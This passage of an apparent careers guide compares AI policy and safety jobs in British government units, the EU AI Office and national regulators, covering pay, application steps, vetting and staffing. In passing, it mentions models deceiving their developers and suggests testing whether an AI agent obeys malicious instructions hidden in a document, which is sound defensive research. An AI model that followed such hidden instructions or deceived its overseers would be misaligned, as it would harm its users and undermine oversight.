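The newest team is the AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it is modelled on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread AI through the public sector and promote growth. It doesn't test AI models, though it is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI in 2023. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Ilott leads its officials and Leung is its security adviser, so it has some interest in risk, but the launch announcement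 was mostly about growth and public services.

The announcement didn't explain how the taskforce would recruit. New units at the centre of government often begin by borrowing officials from elsewhere, which would favour people who are already civil servants.

### Fellowships, the Fast Stream and Ofcom

10DS runs the No 10 Innovation Fellowship for people with strong experience of applying AI. In December 2025 the typical salary was £85,000 to £150,000, and posts usually lasted 12 months and didn't automatically lead to a permanent job. Applicants had a phone call, took a technical test of about four hours, presented their answers, and then had a panel interview that included a review of some of their code. 10DS expected the process to take two to three weeks. An employer could also lend a member of staff and reclaim up to £85,000. Places depended on which projects came up, so later applicants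 may want to check for openings before preparing.

The Fast Stream suits recent graduates better. It normally takes applications once a year, in the autumn, and selects people through online tests and an assessment centre. Recruits then rotate through several postings and have limited control over which ones they get, so joining the scheme doesn't guarantee AI work. If the British policy graduate from the earlier examples missed the autumn round, she will probably have to wait until late 2027 to apply.

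Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which can cover harmful material made with AI. It hires its own staff, who are not civil servants. They learn how to investigate technology companies, which is closer to the work of the EU's AI Office than an i.AI engineer's work is. A candidate who sees Ofcom as a way into Whitehall should first check whether its staff can apply for the civil service's internal vacancies.

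### What the jobs pay

The figures below come from the fellowship's website and three advertisements from 2026: the Incubator for AI's *Strategy Officer (HEO)*, the Incubator for AI's *Senior Full Stack Engineer* and 10DS's *No10 AI Engineer*.

| Post | Date | Salary | UK residence normally expected for vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy officer, i.AI | Closed September 2026 | £36,735–£43,020 | 2 of the past 5 years |
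| Senior engineer, i.AI, Bristol or Manchester | July 2026 | £56,850–£84,080 | 2 of the past 5 years |
| Senior engineer, i.AI, London | July 2026 | £61,620–£88,670 | 2 of the past 5 years |
| AI engineer, 10DS | June 2026 | £73,690–£107,302 | All of the past 5 years |
| No 10 Innovation Fellow | December 2025 | £85,000–£150,000, typically | Depends on the project |

The top of the i.AI engineering range includes a skills allowance of up to £20,100, which doesn't count towards the pension. AISI's allowance doesn't either, but in July its Level 5 engineers had the same minimum base pay and an allowance more than twice as large. An engineer with offers from both therefore has a strong financial reason to choose AISI.

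10DS expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the pay band, and any allowance depends on their technical experience. Their pay may therefore be lower than the quoted £107,302.

i.AI and 10DS require the same level of vetting for these jobs, the Security Check, but expect different periods of residence. The Indian machine learning researcher, who has lived in Britain for four years, meets i.AI's condition and is a year short of the one at 10DS. She would also need the right to work, and neither engineering advertisement offers to sponsor a visa.

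### A standard application, step by step

The 10DS engineering post shows how an ordinary civil service competition works:

1. **Advertisement.** 10DS listed the essential skills, such as building AI applications and writing Python, and four "behaviours". These are the civil service's standard descriptions of how good staff work, and the four here were Delivering at Pace, Communicating and Influencing, Leadership, and Seeing the Big Picture.
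2. **Written application.** Candidates sent a CV and a personal statement explaining how they met the requirements. Some other competitions also ask for a short written example of each behaviour.
3. **Sift.** In the week of 6 July, staff were due to score the applications and reject the weaker ones.
4. **Technical assessment.** Those who passed were to do an online exercise in the week of 20 July, using a language such as Python or R.
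5. **Panel interview.** In the week of 3 August, interviewers would test both the behaviours and technical skills.
6. **Reserve list.** 10DS could keep good candidates it had no room for on a list for 12 months. A department can use such a list to fill the same job or others with closely matching criteria, according to the Cabinet Office's *Senior Civil Servants* (2026). 10DS might also offer a near miss a similar job at a lower grade.
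7. **Vetting.** The successful candidate has to pass the Security Check before starting.

Technologists who could do the job can still fail at the sift, because the people scoring applications look for evidence of each published requirement and can't give marks for skills the application doesn't show. A one-page CV with a list of programming languages and a link to some code may work well at a start-up, but it wouldn't show that the applicant meets most of the 10DS requirements, such as being able to explain technical work to senior people who don't write code.

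Candidates have trouble with the behaviours at interview. Suppose a panel asks for an example of Communicating and Influencing, and an engineer answers, "We moved our payments system to a new cloud provider and cut outages by half." The panel learns what the team achieved but not how the engineer influences people. A better answer would explain that the compliance department opposed the move, and that the engineer met its managers, found they were worried about losing audit records, built a small demonstration to show that the records would survive, and won their agreement within three weeks. This answer would probably score much higher, even though it contains less engineering.

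i.AI's process for engineers feels more like a technology company's. It starts with a short conversation, followed by a take-home test and up to three interviews, one of which reviews the test. Candidates still have to show three behaviours, so they need to prepare examples there too.

Employers are partly at fault. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reports that an audit put the Cabinet Office, now the main department for AI jobs, in its "needs improvement" group.

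Applicants may also give up because of the wait. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2024) gives median hiring times of 25 to 69 days, depending on the department, for all grades below the senior civil service. These figures cover competitions that finished between April and June 2024, before the reorganisation. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) reported an average of 100 days. Hiring may have become faster since then, but the two figures don't show by how much, because a few slow competitions can raise an average well above the median.

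Even 25 days is too long for an engineer with another offer that expires in two weeks. 10DS warns that vetting can take longer, or be impossible, for people who haven't lived in the UK for the full five years. It is safer for them to keep their current job until the clearance comes through.

### What carries over to work on AI risk

Access to internal vacancies is the most measurable benefit of joining one of these units. The government's recruitment website carried 45,566 advertisements in 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2026) says 20,701 of them, or 45.4 per cent, were open only to existing civil servants. A civil servant could therefore apply for about 83 per cent more posts than an outsider. Very few of those posts concern AI risk, though, and the figures don't show whether risk teams advertise internally more or less often than other teams.

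Already working in the civil service matters more when departments are cutting back. The civil service took on 44,310 new entrants in 2024–25, down from 63,330 a year earlier, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service appointments down by 38%*. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) records that the Cabinet Office lost 1,225 staff in 2025, even though the civil service as a whole reached 555,000, its largest size since 2006. All 17 main departments plan workforce savings up to 2028–29. A department that stops hiring from outside may still fill urgent jobs from within. Outsiders also compete with officials at risk of redundancy, who can get an interview under a redeployment scheme if they meet a job's minimum requirements.

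Working in government teaches people how a minister's office commissions advice, whose agreement a proposal needs and how long that agreement takes. Some employers explicitly value this experience. In March 2026, Jobsgopublic's advert for a *Public Sector AI Lead* listed experience in both a department that delivers services and either No 10 or the Cabinet Office as one of several desirable backgrounds. But that job was about using AI in public services. For most i.AI staff, another job of this kind is probably a more natural next step than one on biological weapons or loss of control.

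Subject expertise is harder to acquire this way. An i.AI engineer learns to connect language models to government systems and maintain those connections, which is useful background for discussing what AI can do. The i.AI strategy officer needs even less knowledge of the subject, since the advertisement lists an interest in applied AI as optional. Neither job requires working out how a model might help an attacker or deceive its developers.

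The 10DS job comes closest. Its engineers build agents that plan how to answer a question, gather evidence and run the analysis themselves, and the advertisement describes keeping such systems "reliable, bounded, and analytically sound" as an open research problem. The engineers also set standards for how the team evaluates its AI tools. Someone who did this well would have relevant experience to discuss at an AISI interview, though the systems are meant to help ministers rather than to reveal the worst a model can do.

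There are few documented careers to check this against. Burnikell, Ilott and Beaumont all held jobs elsewhere in government as well as at AISI, but none was an engineer who left a team building public-service tools to work on AI risk. Junior officials' moves rarely leave a public record, so the route could be more common than it looks.

Moving between digital and policy work is difficult in any subject. The Institute for Government has called for mandatory training for digital specialists in how policy is made, and for clearer ways to arrange secondments. Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, expects moves between departments and the wider public sector to become routine (Dunton, *Romeo*, August 2026). If that happens, moving from a digital unit into policy work should get easier, but the same reforms are also meant to shrink the civil service.

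### A software engineer who wants a risk policy job

A British engineer with six years at a payments company might join i.AI in London in January 2027, on the minimum base pay of £61,620 plus a £10,000 allowance, and want to work on AI risk policy two years later. The AI Security Institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* job, from early 2026, is a reasonable model for what might be open to him in 2029. The job was to help ministers and senior officials understand what very advanced AI would mean for their departments.

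AISI required a deep understanding of how such systems are built and how they could endanger national security. Experience in government was desirable but not essential, so the engineer's two years at i.AI would help him most with an optional criterion.

The application included a 500-word statement on AI technology, its connection with national security, and examples of getting results in a fast-changing field. He could draw the examples from his work at i.AI, but the other two topics would require learning outside his normal duties. He could take BlueDot's 40-hour governance course in the evenings, then use some of i.AI's five learning days a year to test whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. If he published the test and wrote a two-page note on what departments should do about the results, he would have evidence that he understood the technology and could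 write about policy.

Candidates who passed the sift had a 20-minute screening interview, a written exercise, a 50-minute interview about their experience and a final 30 minutes with a senior official. The written exercise is probably the biggest risk for engineers who haven't drafted advice before. They could practise by offering to write briefings for i.AI's strategy team, which regularly produces them.

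He would also lose between £23,000 and £31,000 a year, because the post paid between £40,415 and £48,620. A policy job at his current grade might cost him only the £10,000 allowance, but he would be competing with people who had already led policy work.

Because the AISI post was open to the public, he could have applied for a similar job straight from the payments company, with the same course and published test. Two years at i.AI make more sense if AISI isn't hiring, or if he would enjoy building public-service tools even if he never made the later move. AISI's security engineering posts are also worth considering, since they are open to ordinary software engineers and could pay him more than i.AI.

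## How the EU AI Office hires

The AI Office often collects forms from people who would like to join and searches those forms when it has a post to fill, whereas British departments usually advertise a particular job, choose someone and close the competition. The office can therefore look for a tester or a lawyer without starting a new competition each time, but applicants may wait more than a year to learn whether the office wants them.

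### The July 2026 call

The latest call opened in July 2026 and closed at midday on 8 September. The European Commission expected to hire about 40 contract agents through it during 2027, all to enforce the AI Act. The Commission sought technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

The operations jobs may interest people without a law degree or technical background. These staff track the office's dealings with each AI company, sort incoming messages, notice missed deadlines and prepare briefings for colleagues running a case. The Commission wanted experience coordinating work at a regulator or similar body, and treated knowledge of AI policy or technology as a bonus. A well-organised official at a national competition authority would be a plausible candidate.

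Applicants could choose only one profile and could not choose a unit. The Commission advised anyone who fitted several profiles to pick the work that interested them most. Most recruits will join A.2, which handles regulation and compliance, or A.3, the AI safety unit, and their titles and duties may differ from those in the call. Someone who applied hoping to test models for biological risks may want to ask at interview which team has the vacancy and what its staff do in an ordinary week.

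The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. The Commission has warned that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and that it may postpone or stop recruitment. A recruit who starts in mid-2027 would first come up for renewal in 2028, under the new long-term budget.

### From the form to an offer

The German lawyer from the earlier examples would have started by registering twice. On the AI Office's own online form, he would have chosen the legal officer profile and supplied his CV, a motivation letter and details of his diplomas and languages. He would also have registered in the CAST database, run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, for at least one profile in function group IV, the level for graduate jobs (the paralegals are in group III). He needed both registrations because the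 AI Office considers only people in EPSO's database, but registering there would not have told the Office that he wanted to work for it.

He then has to wait for a vacancy. Whenever a post becomes vacant, staff search the stored forms for the "best matches" and may invite those people to take the CAST test, attend an interview, or both. CAST is a computer-based multiple-choice test that has traditionally included verbal and numerical reasoning, which even a good lawyer may need to practise. He can't take it in advance, because candates need an invitation.

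At the interview, a panel would assess more closely whether he could do the particular job. If the panel chose him, he would still have to provide his diplomas and character references, and pass CAST if he hadn't already. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules also apply. He advises technology companies, so he should list his clients early and ask whether he would have to stay out of cases that involve them.

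Recruits could start between January 2027, just under four months after the deadline, and December 2027, about 15 months after it. If an applicant has heard nothing by March, the office may have passed them over or may not yet have had a suitable vacancy.

Being in the AI Office's database doesn't guarantee a lawyer an interview or a job. Most people in it haven't been assessed, unlike those on the reserve list that 10DS keeps in London, who have already passed an interview. There is no queue, because staff search the database again for each vacancy and may want a different kind of lawyer each time. Even if the Commission invites someone to the test or an interview and they do well, it doesn't have to offer them a job.

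The Commission keeps unsuccessful applicants' data for ten years after a call closes, but this is a record-keeping rule and doesn't mean it will consider them for that long. Applicants should fill in a new form when the next call opens. Describing their experience in the call's terms probably also helps, because the person searching may be comparing hundreds of forms with one job description.

### Temporary agents and permanent officials

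The AI Office can use temporary agents for more senior or specialised posts. In May 2025 it was looking for a team leader to work on the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's product safety laws, which cover goods such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), the notice for this job, shows that outsiders have low priority in filling it.

The Commission had already circulated the vacancy among its own staff, other EU institutions and "laureates", people who have passed a competition to become permanent officials. These candidates had priority, and the Commission could hire an outsider as a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit. Outsiders emailed a CV and an application form. A panel picked a small number to interview, and the rest received no reply.

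The job required a master's in law and at least five years of legal practice, including four leading or coordinating a team. Candidates also needed five years' experience of the relevant product safety laws. Even so, an outsider would normally have started at AD5, the lowest grade for administrators, unless the EU had a competition in the same field at a higher grade. The Commission could justify AD6 or AD7, and AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. The vacancy was open to existing officials up to AD12. An experienced lawyer from a private firm could therefore have managed officials who earned more.

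A temporary agent's first contract lasts one to three years and starts with nine months of probation. It can be extended once, by up to two years, for a maximum of five years in total. The maximum for contract agents in the 2026 call is six years.

People who pass a competition, known as laureates, still need a department to choose them before they become permanent officials, but the competition doesn't have to be about AI. An economist or lawyer could join another part of the Commission as an official, then apply for AI Office vacancies, where officials get priority. This may take years, but the job then has no end date. A contract agent who wants to stay beyond six years would do well to enter a competition long before the limit.

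### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In its March 2024 hiring round, the Commission sought only technologists. It held a second round that July, and Transformer reported that the two rounds together produced 27 technology specialists. Interviews for the March round were due to run from late spring to autumn, so some applicants probably waited half a year or more for an interview.

The AI Office opened a separate call for lawyers and policy specialists only in December 2024, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Anyone hired through that call would have started in 2025, when the office also sought its product safety team leader.

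In November 2025 the office was planning to add 53 staff. They would handle enforcement that the Commission wanted to bring to Brussels and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Some of the 40 posts in the 2026 call may come from this plan.

The 2026 call advertised technical and legal jobs together and added paralegals and operations staff. The change fits the office's new work. Officials writing guidelines mainly need to understand the law and the technology. Once they start investigating companies, they also need staff to keep the evidence in order and track late replies.

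### Pay

For the 2024 round, artificialintelligenceact.eu published examples of monthly pay after tax. A recruit with two years' experience, moving to Brussels with a partner and no children, would have earned about €4,180. The same person with more than five years' experience would have earned about €4,670, or about €6,170 with two children under six. The children added about €1,500 a month, three times as much as the extra experience. The EU pays family allowances on top of a fixed salary scale, and managers have little room to offer more to candidates who are in demand.

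All three examples assumed the person had never lived in Belgium. EU staff who move to Belgium for the job can get an expatriation allowance, so anyone already in Brussels for a think tank job or a Talos placement may want to check whether they would still qualify. EU institutions tax their staff themselves, at low rates, so the advertised salaries are better than they look.

Junior pay at the AI Office is close to AISI's. The first example is about €50,000 a year after tax. AISI's lowest technical salary in July 2026, £65,000, leaves about £48,000 (roughly €55,000) after British income tax and national insurance. The gap is much wider for experienced engineers. AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000 leaves about €100,000, while the contract agent with more than five years' experience and no children took home about €56,000. The EU figures are two years older and have probably risen since,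 but not by enough to change the comparison.

### The two posts that stayed empty

When the AI Office opened in June 2024, it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission expected to announce both appointments that summer at the earliest, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

The post of safety unit head took 18 months to fill. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported the appointment on 19 December 2025 and added that a recent departure was likely to bring further changes among the office's leaders.

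The Commission took even longer to find a lead scientific adviser. It looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the Commission was highly unlikely to have a suitable scientist already, and that a well-known outsider would attract other researchers. The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024. Dozens of people applied, but the post was still vacant in May 2025, according to Kroet (2025), *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

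The Commission wanted a European for this job. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after critics, including President Macron of France, objected to giving the post to someone from outside the EU. The Commission pointed out that its rules allow such appointments under certain conditions, but officials have good reason to avoid a similar embarrassment over a job that involves judging American companies.

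The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate as its Lead Scientific Advisor in the summer of 2026, about two years after the office opened and at least a year and a half after applications closed. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, listed him as representing Italy among the experts appointed to the Scientific Panel on 1 June. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the new job as enforcement was beginning, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentioned it at the start of August. He was therefore appointed between June and the very beginning of August.

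A shortage of applicants can't fully explain that delay, although some of the dozens who applied may have been unsuitable. The vacancy's effects are harder to judge. The Centre for Future Generations had predicted that without a strong scientist the office would struggle to recruit others. The safety unit grew to about 40 people before Abate arrived, but there is no way of knowing who decided not to apply because of the vacancy.

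### How many people work there

When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). The table shows staff numbers from then on.

| Date | People in post | Planned or announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | 140 in total | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act | | Voss |
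| May 2025 | About 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140, of whom more than 40 in the safety unit | | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | | 38 more | McNeil |
| August 2026 | 71 in the safety and compliance units together | About 40 more in 2027 | Politis |

On these figures, the office grew by about 80 people in two years, or three to four a month. To add 40 in 2027, it would have to keep up that pace and also replace people who left, such as those who went to AISI.

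The office has tended to hire more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it expected to have about 160 people by the end of the year, but in mid-2026 the Commission still gave its size as "more than 140".

The 38 people in McNeil's 31 July Associated Press report are probably the 40 or so contract agents in the July call. If so, most of them won't start until 2027, so adding them to the 140 gives a forecast rather than the current headcount.

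Reports also differ on the size of the safety unit. The Commission counted more than 40 people there in mid-2026, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 on 28 July. In October Uuk cited a New York Times figure of about 40. People may have left and joined between these dates, or the higher count may include staff on loan, trainees or recruits who had yet to start. The total of 71 doesn't show which count is right, since it would leave 35 people in the compliance unit on the lower count and about 31 on the higher, and both are believable. "About 40" is a fair description for most purposes.

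Using the number 36 for the whole enforcement effort, as AI Founders did, can mislead readers more seriously. The number excludes the national authorities and the compliance unit, which shares responsibility for the rules on general-purpose AI.

### Why hiring has been slow

In autumn 2025 Transformer asked politicians and specialists why the office was struggling to recruit. They blamed pay, procedure, nationality and Brussels itself.

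Salaries in the job notices that Transformer found ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said most Europeans would consider this good money, but it couldn't compete with what AI experts earn elsewhere. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. The AI Office has nothing similar to the allowance AISI uses to address this problem. Some people accept the lower pay anyway. Simon Möller, for example, came to the safety unit from Google.

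Hiring takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. This is probably the easiest cause to address, since it doesn't require more money for salaries. If the rules allowed it, the office could test and interview its most promising applicants while it waited for the budget, then make offers as soon as the posts existed. Under the 2026 call, a researcher with an offer from a company would have to turn it down in September for the chance of a one-year contract sometime the following year.

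The nationality requirement reduces the number of candidates, and Transformer also reported pressure to balance hires among the 27 member states. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed rule and suspected an unspoken political preference. The notice for the team leader is consistent with such a preference. In it, the Commission especially encouraged applicants from 15 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserved no posts for them and promised to choose on merit. Being German might help the lawyer a little against an equally good candidate from a well-represented country. The delay this preference adds to an appointment is much harder to estimate.

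Siddhi Pal of interface pointed out that Europe's AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. The AI Office's contract posts are all in Brussels. AISI is in London, where many of these experts live, and recruits from almost every country for technical jobs, so it would probably have an advantage over the AI Office even if the salaries were equal.

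These explanations are the opinions of a few well-informed people, and nobody has separated the effects of the different causes. The importance of each cause also depends on the job. Low pay matters most for senior engineers who could work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A paralegal is unlikely to have an offer from either, so the slow procedure and the one-year contract are probably bigger deterrents.

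### Calls for 160 or 200 staff

Voss made the larger demand in December 2024, for more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. He based the figure on comparisons with other teams rather than a list of tasks. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had promised 200 staff for the team enforcing the EU's law on online platforms, and Voss thought AI deserved the same. He also compared the roughly 30 people then working on the Act with more than 150 at AISI, which had no law to enforce. He complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act in December 2023 but seemed to be spreading them across the whole office, including teams that promote AI.

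By August 2026, eight months after his deadline, the two units had just over a third of the number he wanted.

Pour Demain's target of 160 people by 2030 is lower and gives the Commission more time. According to Christoph's summary, the think tank found that the office's planned staff and budget looked too small for the enforcement work ahead. Pour Demain's target covers only the supervision of general-purpose AI, while Voss's demand covered everything the two units do. The compliance unit also runs the secretariat for a board of national governments, follows technical standards and manages a help desk for companies, so only some of the 71 people in the two units count towards the 160.

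If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Even if all of them supervise general-purpose AI, reaching 160 by 2030 would take another 49. Contract limits will make this harder. A technology specialist who joined in late 2024 on a contract capped at six years would have to leave, or find another kind of post, in late 2030. The office could therefore lose its most experienced testers around the time it is supposed to reach full strength.

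Virkkunen's main public answer on capacity came in mid-2026, when she cited the safety unit's technical staff in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, according to Agence Europe. Outside help is useful for testing a model, but Commission staff still have to run the case. The July call for 40 more people addressed the criticism more than her reply did.

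Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Uuk, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. More posts would not fix those methods. Because the office can take up to 15 months to bring in an applicant, it will often be hiring for the previous year's problems.

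## National institutes and regulators in other capitals

People can also enforce the AI Act from a national capital. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems, including the bans and the duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves and supervises the independent bodies that check high-risk systems before they go on sale. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, lists these requirements. Most of the work concerns particular products and uses of AI, not general-purpose models.

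Months before the August 2025 deadline, at least half of the 27 EU member states had not made clear which authority would enforce the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* (2025). The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* explains. Some authorities may therefore do much of their hiring in 2027 or later.

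### Ireland

Ireland gave the work to existing regulators. A government list from September 2025 had 15 of them, including the central bank, the media regulator and the health service. A new body, the AI Office of Ireland, coordinates them and is meant to give them access to technical experts. It is separate from the Commission's AI Office.

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* sets out how the Irish office can hire. The office can recruit as many people as it considers appropriate, but two ministers have to agree to the numbers, grades and pay. Public service recruitment law applies, so applicants should expect formal competitions. The office can also hire consultants, and it can borrow public sector employees if they and the minister consent. It could offer something like AISI's technical talent allowance only if both ministers agreed.

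In May 2026 the AI Office of Ireland had only a "skeleton staff", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, started that summer. The advertisement for the job, reproduced in JobSearchPlace's *Chief Executive Officer Public jobs*, asked for senior leadership experience, a deep understanding of AI and knowledge of EU law. Byrne had worked for the regulators of doctors, health and social care professionals, and utilities, and held a professional diploma in AI, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). A career in regulation evidently mattered more than a research record. The board has more technical knowledge. Its members include an emeritus professor of computing and Shutterstock's senior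 director of AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*.

Smaller Irish regulators are hiring too. In November 2026 the Commission for Railway Regulation, which has 19 staff, advertised two permanent posts in a division it had set up that February. According to a sponsored article, *Hiring begins for cyber security, critical infrastructure and AI regulation inspectors* (Kitson, 2026), the senior inspector needs an honours degree or higher in a relevant subject and at least three years in cybersecurity governance, audit or similar work. That person will run the division's day-to-day work, help write its procedures, guide a junior inspector and represent the regulator at EU level, which is more responsibility than most people with three years' experience would get in Brussels.

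However, AI is a small part of the job. The division also enforces EU laws on cybersecurity and on keeping critical services running, and its AI duties mainly concern cableways, such as the cable car to Dursey Island. An inspector would learn to audit a company and write up the evidence, skills the AI Office values, but would learn little about the most advanced models.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a better choice for someone who wants to work on those models. It is the lead regulator under EU data protection law for the many large technology companies with their EU headquarters in Dublin. Its staff grew from 213 to 251 during 2024. The commission's Dale Sunderland told a conference in May 2026 that it had dealt with 180 AI products and services in four years, and that companies had mostly accepted its recommendations. It went to court when X did not accept its recommendations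 on using personal data to train models. Sunderland also said the commission needed more staff and technical expertise, which is encouraging for applicants, although regulators have an interest in asking for both.

### Germany and France

Germany gave the main job of enforcing the EU AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways. It became the market surveillance authority and national point of contact on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Other agencies help, and the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), estimates how many specialist posts several of them would need.

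| Authority | Specialist posts needed (March 2026 estimate) | Posts in the higher service |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 33.2 | 23 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | 11 |
| ZITiS, which develops technology for the security agencies | 8 | 5 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | 1 |

The total is about 59, not far below the 71 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance units in August 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur would need another 9.8 support posts. The industry association Bitkom put the increase at just over 60 staff and argued that the authorities would have to use AI extensively themselves to cope. All these figures are plans. The number of posts actually created will depend on future budgets, and the bill provides for a review that could change the figures.

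About two-thirds of the specialist posts are in the higher service, the top career track, which normally requires a master's degree. Lawyers who have passed both German state examinations can also enter it, so the German lawyer from the earlier examples would avoid the doubt over whether the Commission counts his examinations as a master's. The work is in German, which rules out many of the foreigners he would compete with in Brussels.

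Germany's 16 states supervise their own public bodies' use of AI, and they may find it harder to recruit. The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, doubted in its response to the draft law (*Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf*, 2026) that every state data protection authority could find the staff it needed. The association was arguing for more central control, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Even so, the bill's estimates have states and municipalities bearing about €33 million of the €49 million annual cost to public authorities, so a German speaker would be wise to look for jobs beyond the federal agencies.

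France's institute is harder to apply to. The government launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. According to LNE (2025), INESIA brings together four organisations: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms; and LNE itself, a measurement and testing laboratory that has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

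The relevant vacancies are therefore at the four members, which have very different cultures. A computer science researcher would probably fit in best at Inria, where many people work in English. An engineer who likes designing repeatable tests might prefer LNE. Jobs at ANSSI are more likely to require French citizenship or security clearance. Spain instead created a dedicated agency, AESIA, the first of its kind in the EU, so applicants there have a single employer to follow.

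### How a ministry lends an official to Brussels

National officials can also join the AI Office without leaving their employer, as seconded national experts. The process normally works like this:

1. **Vacancy.** The Commission sends a description of the post to national governments through their missions in Brussels.
2. **Permission.** An official asks their employer to support an application. This is often the hardest step, because the ministry will lose a member of staff and keep paying for them.
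3. **Selection.** The mission forwards the application, and the Commission team with the vacancy interviews the candidates it likes.
4. **Agreement.** The Commission and the employer agree the dates and terms in writing.
5. **Secondment.** The official works under the Commission's direction. The employer continues to pay the salary and social security, and the Commission usually adds a daily allowance for living costs.
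6. **Return.** The first period is usually no longer than two years. Extensions can normally bring the total to four, after which the official goes home.

Norway's digital ministry seconded Alex Moltzau to the AI Office. He started on the day the office opened, in the unit that handles regulation and compliance, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. Norway isn't in the EU but takes part in its single market, so Norwegians can be seconded experts even though they couldn't apply for the 2026 contract agent posts.

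Moltzau could start work at the AI Office at once, while it was still recruiting. He led its work on regulatory sandboxes and co-wrote the draft rules for them. He also helped with recruitment and put together the AI Pact, in which companies promise to follow parts of the AI Act early. More than 230 organisations had made voluntary pledges by the time he left, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*, though that number doesn't show how many changed what they did.

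Norway plans to follow the same AI rules as the EU, and the Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* announced a new unit, AI Norway, within the national Digitalisation Agency. Moltzau, an official who knew the Act from the inside and knew the people enforcing it, returned to Norway to help set up the unit and now works on the country's computing capacity for AI.

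The lender can also lose the official for good if they later take a job at the AI Office, as Sabrina Küspert did. A ministry with only two or three AI specialists may refuse a secondment for that reason. Officials who want a secondment should explain what they will bring back, such as knowledge of how the Commission runs an investigation.

Moltzau's career also suggests that secondment may not be limited to long-serving officials. Before Brussels he worked for a national AI research consortium, and he went to the AI Office on a "foreign service contract". A government short of specialists might occasionally hire an outsider in order to second them, particularly if it is a small country that wants influence in Brussels. A candidate could ask their national ministry, though a posting isn't guaranteed.

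### The institutes in Canada and Asia

Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all set up AI safety institutes in 2024. Like AISI, they have no law to enforce. They differ most in their host organisation, which largely determines who can work there.

| Country | Host at launch | Main working language | Role of outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal industry department | English and French | CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects led by academics |
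| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Japanese | The first director came from an insurance company |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | English | University researchers do much of the work |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Korean | The first director was a university professor |

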